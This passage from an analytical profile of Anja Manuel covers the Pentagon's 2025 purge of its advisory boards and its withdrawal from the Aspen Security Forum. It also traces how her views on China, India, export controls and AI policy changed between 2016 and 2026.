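On April 23, 2025, Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, dismissed every member of the department's advisory committees. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025), cited a 45-day review and a need for "fresh thinking". Manuel's current biography lists her as a former member. He probably dismissed her then, unless she had left earlier, for instance when Austin did in January.

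The Intercept's *Hegseth Purges Defense Advisory Board After MAGA Came For It* (2025) connected the decision to a Trump loyalist's attack on the board shortly before on Tucker Carlson's show. The broadcast may have hastened the decision, but a 45-day review must have begun by early March. The order also covered every advisory committee in the department, and nothing suggests that Hegseth had Manuel in mind.

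*Defense Policy Board renewed* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the Pentagon re-established the board that August with room for up to 20 members. In 2026 Hegseth appointed 15 people, including the investor Marc Andreessen and the conservative writer Michael Anton. NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge* (2026) described them as allies of the president. The chairman is Robert Lighthizer, Trump's first trade representative.

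### The Pentagon's withdrawal in 2025

On July 14, 2025, the day before that year's Forum opened, the Pentagon withdrew its speakers, about a dozen according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon withdraws senior military leaders from national security forum*. They included the directors of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and the head of the unit that buys commercial technology for the military. Air Force Times' *Pentagon yanks speakers from Aspen Security Forum, blasts its values* (2025) listed AI and national security among the subjects they were due to discuss.

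The Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said the department pulled its speakers because the Forum had invited former officials who were "architects of chaos abroad and failure at home" and because it promoted "the evil of globalism" and hatred of the president. She did not name the officials. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon pulls speakers from Aspen Security Forum day before event* (2025) pointed out that the previous year's speakers had included people from Trump's first administration.

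The Pentagon may also have had a more practical motive. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, was due to speak a few weeks after someone leaked his agency's finding that American strikes had done little damage to Iran's nuclear sites. According to Jewish Insider's *Pentagon yanks officials from bipartisan Aspen forum* (2025), many people had hoped to hear him on the subject. Trump had said the strikes destroyed the sites, so withdrawing Kruse avoided an awkward interview. This would not explain why the Pentagon withdrew everyone else.

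The Forum replied mildly that it had invited senior members of the administration, including several at cabinet level, and that it would miss the Pentagon but "our invitations remain open" (Axios, *Pentagon abruptly withdraws from Aspen Security Forum*, 2025). Its restraint was probably wise, because a conference that depends on serving officials has little to gain from quarrelling with them.

Officials from other parts of the administration kept attending. In December 2025 Andy Baker, the deputy national security advisor, discussed the new National Security Strategy with Manuel off the record at the Washington edition. Greer and the chairman of the US Arctic Research Commission spoke publicly in July 2026.

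The 2026 agenda lists no serving American officer or Pentagon official. It does include Lighthizer, who appeared as chairman of the board from which Hegseth had removed Manuel and her fellow members. It also includes John Phelan, whom the administration had already ousted as secretary of the Navy. Vice Admiral Trey Whitworth, one of the officers the Pentagon had withdrawn the year before, returned after retiring to host a talk about a book on AI in warfare.

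### Bipartisan forum or closed establishment?

The Forum has a strong claim to balance between the parties. The 2026 speakers included Mark Esper, a defense secretary under Trump, and Penny Pritzker, Barack Obama's commerce secretary. Karl Rove, George W. Bush's political strategist, spoke there, and so did the head of Newsmax, a pro-Trump television network. Two former Obama aides recorded their podcast on the main stage.

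The Forum is also useful to people who don't attend, because reporters can question officials there on the record. In 2026, NOTUS quoted two Republican senators who were attending, Bill Cassidy and John Cornyn, in a report that Trump's claims of election tampering had found little support even within his party. In *SITREP*, a newsletter report from the 2025 event, Anderson (2025) credited the Forum with promoting honest conversations about security between leaders in government and private industry.

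In its criticism, the conservative site Townhall cited the $95 million that the Aspen Institute spent on public policy programs in 2022, including work on the environment and racial justice. That figure covers the whole institute, so it is weak evidence about a security conference that Rice co-chairs.

A better objection is that the Forum and the institute hold a very specific view of the world, as an interviewee, Kelly, said in the Aspen Times' *‘Globalism’ prompts Pentagon to withdraw senior military officials from Aspen Security Forum*. This view, usually called liberal internationalism, is roughly the belief that the United States should lead through alliances, trade and international institutions. Republicans and Democrats of the Bush and Obama years largely shared it, so a panel can include both parties and still leave out much of the American debate about foreign policy.

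The program partly answers this. Lighthizer and Greer, who reject much of the old consensus on trade, both appeared in 2026. The range of views on alliances and military commitments looks narrower. The NATO panel consisted of a German official, a former deputy head of the alliance, its former military commander and Brose, whose company sells weapons. None was an obvious choice to argue that the United States should leave Europe's defense to Europeans, a view many of the president's supporters hold.

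The Strategy Group is easier to criticize as closed than the Security Forum, because it chooses its members and meets in private. This arrangement has a benefit, since people with reputations to protect are more willing to test an unpopular idea among colleagues they trust. But the group's leaders have known one another for a long time. Rice was secretary of state when Burns was under secretary and Manuel was his aide, and two decades later the three sign the group's publications together.

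## What has she taught and written about Asia, technology and AI?

### Teaching at Stanford

Manuel has taught at Stanford for most of her years as a consultant. According to Stanford, she was a lecturer and research affiliate from 2009 to 2019 and returned in 2024. Her courses have covered technology policy and American foreign policy in Asia, and she designed the Asia course for the university's International Policy Studies program. A ChinaFile biography last updated in May 2021 still lists her as a lecturer there, but that line probably comes from an older version.

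Her writing covers the same two subjects. In 2016 she published a book on China and India as rising powers, and since 2019 she has written mostly about technology, increasingly about AI.

### This Brave New World

Simon & Schuster published Manuel's book *This Brave New World* in May 2016. In it, she argued that the United States should build good relations with both China and India as they became great powers, and not simply use India as a counterweight to China.

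She started from a forecast that by 2030 Asia would surpass North America and Europe combined in economic power, population and military spending. According to SuperSummary's *This Brave New World*, a study guide, she thought China and India would be able to block most international decisions, so Washington would need both of them on climate change and trade. She also thought their growth would help Americans by creating export markets, and that close economic ties would make a war more costly for everyone. The military part of the forecast now looks very unlikely, since the United States alone spent more on its forces in 2024 than all of Asia did. Her argument doesn't depend on it, though, because either country can already hold up a climate or trade agreement.

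The book opens with two dinners in September 2015. At a banquet for Xi Jinping in Seattle, the Americans and the Chinese sat at separate tables. A few days later, at a Silicon Valley dinner for Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, the guests mixed easily. Manuel thought Americans respected China but distrusted it, and were comfortable with India but underestimated it.

She questioned both attitudes, using the United Nations as her example. Small (2016), in *A Fresh Take on American Relations with India and China*, quotes her account of India's term on the Security Council in 2011–2012, when American officials "nearly tore their hair in frustration". In 2014 China voted with the United States in the General Assembly more often than India did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because General Assembly resolutions are mostly symbolic and China's more serious disagreements with Washington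 tend to come up in the Security Council, where it has a veto.

Manuel advised treating China and India as "adolescent" powers still learning their roles. In her view, Washington should keep its alliances strong and set clear limits, but give way where the other side had a legitimate interest. For example, she wanted the United States to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development lender that China had set up and the Obama administration had stayed out of.

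Manuel's model was Britain's patient acceptance of the rise of the United States in the nineteenth century. Britain had also tried to support friendly countries against a growing rival, but this failed, and she expected the same result if Washington relied only on backing India against China.

The American precedent is hard to apply to China. Britain was giving way to another democracy an ocean away while it grew more worried about Germany. China claims territory and waters that American allies and partners also claim, so Washington has no authority to give up much of what it might concede to Beijing.

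### What reviewers thought

Most reviewers liked the book. FPRI's *Two Suns Rising East* (2016), a review for the *Wall Street Journal*, called it thoughtful and said much of its new material came from her conversations with senior officials in both countries. Small, an Asia specialist at the German Marshall Fund think tank, wrote that it connected the different strands of policy as well as any book he had read. But he expected many security analysts to reject her thesis. Even within the Obama administration, many officials had largely given up hope that China would behave as a responsible partner in Asia.

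The publisher's page also carries endorsements from Rice and Burns, but their praise deserves less weight because Rice was Manuel's business partner and Burns her former superior.

*The new world troika*, in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, found the book well researched but its observations "not novel". Wolven (2016) was harsher in *This Brave New World*, a review for the *Washington Independent Review of Books*. He thought the last part, on strategy, was by far the strongest, and that the earlier chapters read like an encyclopedia. He objected most to her habit of measuring everything by economic growth. Her chapter on women, for instance, covers infanticide and rape but concentrates on how violence holds back the economy. He also found her recommendations, such as "Cooperate, cooperate, cooperate", vague.

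The charge of vagueness seems fair. A Chinese diplomat told Manuel that building an airstrip on the disputed Spratly Islands was "like building a fountain in your own backyard". Her general advice is to combine firm deterrence with regular contact between the armed forces. This is sensible, but it doesn't help an official choose between the two when the airstrip is already half built.

She was more specific about trade. In *This Brave New World*, a *Washington Times* review, Bakshian (2016) quoted her as saying that tariffs aimed at China "would just move these jobs to other low-wage countries". Trump imposed such tariffs two years later, and a good deal of production did move to countries such as Vietnam and Mexico.

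### The turn to technology

By 2019 Manuel's tone on China had changed. Freeman Spogli Institute's *How to Win the Technology Race with China* summarizes a talk she gave in Palo Alto that May. In a longer paper that October, *Compete, Contest and Collaborate*, Manuel, Singh and Paine (2019) began with the charge that China "systematically extracts advanced technology from the West". They wrote that China did this legally, by buying into American companies and collecting open research, and illegally, through hacking and espionage.

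They considered three technologies critical: AI, semiconductors and 5G mobile networks. They compared AI to the steam engine and electricity because it could change almost every industry. They feared that AI would give China's military an edge, that China would sell AI surveillance systems to dictators, and that armies would adopt autonomous weapons before anyone had agreed on rules for them.

The program had three parts. One part, "contest," covered defensive measures such as export controls and sanctions, which they wanted the government to apply narrowly. They thought it was legitimate to keep Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, out of American 5G networks. But they thought the government went too far in May 2019 when it put Huawei on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to a foreign company. The listing cut Huawei off from Intel's chips and Google's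 Android system, which in their view harmed American companies without improving security.

"Compete" meant spending more on research and setting common rules with allies. They proposed a "Tech 10" of countries with shared values: the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan and South Korea. They argued that acting alone did not work, because Chinese investors had moved into Indian technology companies once Washington made American ones harder to buy. They also suggested national "moonshots", or ambitious joint projects between government and industry, and gave the example of artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. "Collaborate" meant working with China on clean energy and some health technologies. In her talk, Manuel had added non-military AI and "even some semiconductors".

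Some of the paper's numbers are unreliable. Manuel and her co-authors wrote that Chinese venture investments in American companies reached $72 billion in 2015, or 16 percent of the total, which would have made the American venture market worth $450 billion, several times its real size. They also wrote that China aimed to make 70 percent of the world's chips by 2025, when the target usually reported was 70 percent of China's own needs. They put the cost of raising federal research spending from 0.7 to 1 percent of GDP at about $200 billion. The increase would have been roughly $65 billion a year, so the larger sum may cover several years. The paper's argument for research spending and joint action does not depend on these figures.

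The Aspen Strategy Group reprinted the paper in a 2020 book. Manuel, Singh and Paine (2020) added an epigraph to this version of *Compete, Contest, and Collaborate*: China sees technological supremacy as a source of economic and military dominance, and "so too should the United States".

### "Fanciful" export controls

Manuel developed these ideas in The Wire China's *Anja Manuel on Why the U.S. Needs to Play Offense* (2021), an interview from the first weeks of Joe Biden's presidency. She had expanded her list of important technologies to six by adding quantum computing, biotechnology and financial technology. She considered semiconductors the most important, because the most advanced chips supply the processing power for AI. She thought many of the best AI academics were in the United States, Canada and Britain, but that China was quickly getting better at putting AI to use.

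She called it "fanciful" to think the United States could "export control your way out" of the competition. During the Cold War, Washington could contain some of the most advanced chips because they went only into missiles. By 2021, American companies were designing chips that factories in Taiwan and South Korea made for customers everywhere. She also worried that if Washington kept limiting what TSMC, Taiwan's main chipmaker, could sell to mainland China, Beijing might be tempted to blockade the island to get the chips.

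Manuel preferred to "play offense" through research grants, tax credits, broadband and science education. She had heard that one large research bill was unlikely to pass, but in 2022 Congress passed a version of it along with subsidies for chip factories. That October, the government also imposed much stricter controls on chip exports. It had followed her advice on offense, but it relied far more on defensive measures such as these than she had recommended.

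By then she had also adjusted the "Tech 10". The original list left out Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its factories, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the interview she suggested a working group on semiconductors that included both.

Manuel had recently worked with Artie Bienenstock and others on a report about Chinese students and researchers for the University of California San Diego. They wanted the government to vet visas better and universities to enforce their conflict-of-interest rules. More controversially, they proposed classifying highly sensitive research with military uses and moving it to national laboratories. But they wanted most research to stay open, partly because American scientists collaborate with scientists in China more than with those in any other country.

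Her comments on financial technology deserve more caution. She said China was well ahead in payments and that "well-meaning regulators" were "hobbling some of our most innovative companies". She had been on the board of the payments company Ripple since 2017, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had sued Ripple two months before the interview appeared. The Wire China did not mention her board seat in its introduction or biographical box. She may have raised it herself, since the published interview was edited, and she could be right about China's payment systems in any case. But readers needed to know about Ripple to judge her complaint about regulators.

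### The risks of AI

Manuel discussed AI at greater length in February 2025 on *Possible*, a podcast hosted by Aria Finger and Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and invests in AI companies. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised many Americans with a model nearly as good as the best American ones. An automated digest of Possible's *Anja Manuel on AI, China, and national security* (2025) paraphrases her remarks.

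According to the digest, she was most concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks, AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict. She wanted safety testing of large language models to focus on such dangers. She also wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI and other technologies with military uses, so that it could influence the values behind them.

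The Possible episode's list of topics includes "the helpfulness of AI Safety Institutes", the government bodies that test advanced models, which suggests that she approved of them. Four months later the Trump administration renamed the American institute, dropping the word "safety". The episode also covered international treaties and how to make one on cyberwarfare work.

Manuel favored unofficial talks with China, like those her group at Aspen runs, to build trust and discuss AI safety. Chinese participants might reasonably ask why they should cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to stay ahead of them. During the Cold War, Washington negotiated arms control with Moscow for decades while refusing to sell it advanced computers, which suggests that the two aims are compatible. But those agreements covered missiles that satellites could count, and AI models are much harder to monitor.

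In the 2019 paper, Manuel and her co-authors wanted norms for the safe use of AI, but they also listed artificial general intelligence as a goal for a national project, alongside a quantum supercomputer. By 2025 AI systems were capable enough that testing them for specific dangers had become practical, and she gave such testing much more attention than in 2019.

### China's New Technology Trap

At Aspen's December 2025 event, Manuel called for keeping the most advanced chips from China. This is compatible with what she said in 2021, since she had always accepted narrow controls that allies applied together. But she had clearly become stricter since 2019, when she complained about Huawei losing Intel's chips and hoped for cooperation on some semiconductors. The AI boom after 2022 is a good reason for this change, because it made advanced chips far more valuable to armies and intelligence services.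 She also advises Applied Materials, whose interest in such controls is mixed.

In *China's New Technology Trap*, a July 2026 article for The Wire China, Manuel discussed technology that China might withhold from the United States. She wrote that the comforting story Americans had long told themselves, "We invent, they copy us", was badly out of date, and named open-source AI models, drones, robotics, electric vehicles, batteries and self-driving systems as fields in which China now leads. American companies have much to learn from China, she argued, but Beijing is tightening its legal control over its best technology just when they may need it.

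Manuel had earlier told part of that comforting story herself. In 2019 she and her co-authors credited companies such as Huawei and the drone maker DJI with real innovation, but they emphasized what China took from others far more.

She was right about the direction of Chinese law. In *Expanding Tools Control Foreign-Related Economic Activity*, Hope counted three new sets of rules since March 2026 that give Beijing more control over foreign business, in part to stop companies in critical sectors from moving out of its reach. Chinese researchers have also drawn up a method for choosing which technologies to restrict, according to Trivium China's *China is rethinking its industrial technology export controls*. A technology must be important to China and hard for others to replace, and the harm to China from restricting it must be acceptable. In an unfinished trial, the researchers identified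 63 technologies in which China leads or is competing for the lead. Their list is not government policy.

### From 2016 to 2026

In 2016 Manuel thought Washington was in danger of treating China too much as a rival. In 2019 she thought Washington was competing badly, with too many barriers and too little investment. Her view of Chinese growth also changed. The book presents it mainly as an opportunity for American exporters, while her later work is mostly about industries in which Chinese success could threaten American security.

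Her view of India also changed. In the book, she warned Americans not to assume that India shared their values, and said relations were good mostly because India was also worried about China. In 2019 she and her co-authors included India in the "Tech 10" as a country with shared values. The earlier warning has proved more accurate. In August 2025 the United States raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 percent, partly because India kept buying Russian oil.

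She has consistently favored working with allies, keeping most research open and talking to Beijing. Clean energy appears as an area for cooperation in the book, the 2019 paper and the 2021 interview.

China's conduct explains part of the change. After the book came out, Xi abolished presidential term limits, detained large numbers of Uighurs and ended most political freedom in Hong Kong. Opinion in Washington hardened in the same years, and Manuel's views moved in the same direction as those of most of her colleagues there, though she was slower than many to support broad restrictions. It is unclear from her published arguments how much she was responding to China and how much to the people around her.

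### Is it a race?

Manuel has often described the competition as a race, and she used the word in the titles of a talk and a paper in 2019. In 2021 she supported this description with history, saying that the empires with the best technology have tended to lead, from China with gunpowder and the compass to Britain with steamboats and repeating firearms.

Colin Kahl, a defense official under Biden who now directs the Stanford institute that published both works, rejected that way of thinking about AI in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. He was responding to the Trump administration's AI action plan, not to Manuel. The plan treated AI as a race with one finish line and one winner, who would gain overwhelming economic and military advantages. Kahl thought this misleading because the two countries are taking different paths to AI leadership, according to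 the copy of the article in QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). He concluded that neither could achieve real dominance.

Kahl does think there is a competition that the United States should care about. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, he worried that if China dominated the world's AI systems, it would build the Communist Party's values into them. Manuel had expressed much the same fear in 2019.

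Manuel differs from the action plan mainly in what she means by winning. She has sought a lasting American lead in a handful of technologies, which is a more modest goal than the plan's single victory, but she still assumes that one country can lead in all of them. Her 2026 article makes that assumption harder to defend. If China leads in batteries, drones and open-source AI models while the United States leads in advanced chips, each depends on the other for something it cannot easily replace. A policy of denying technology to China therefore has to account for what China can withhold in return.
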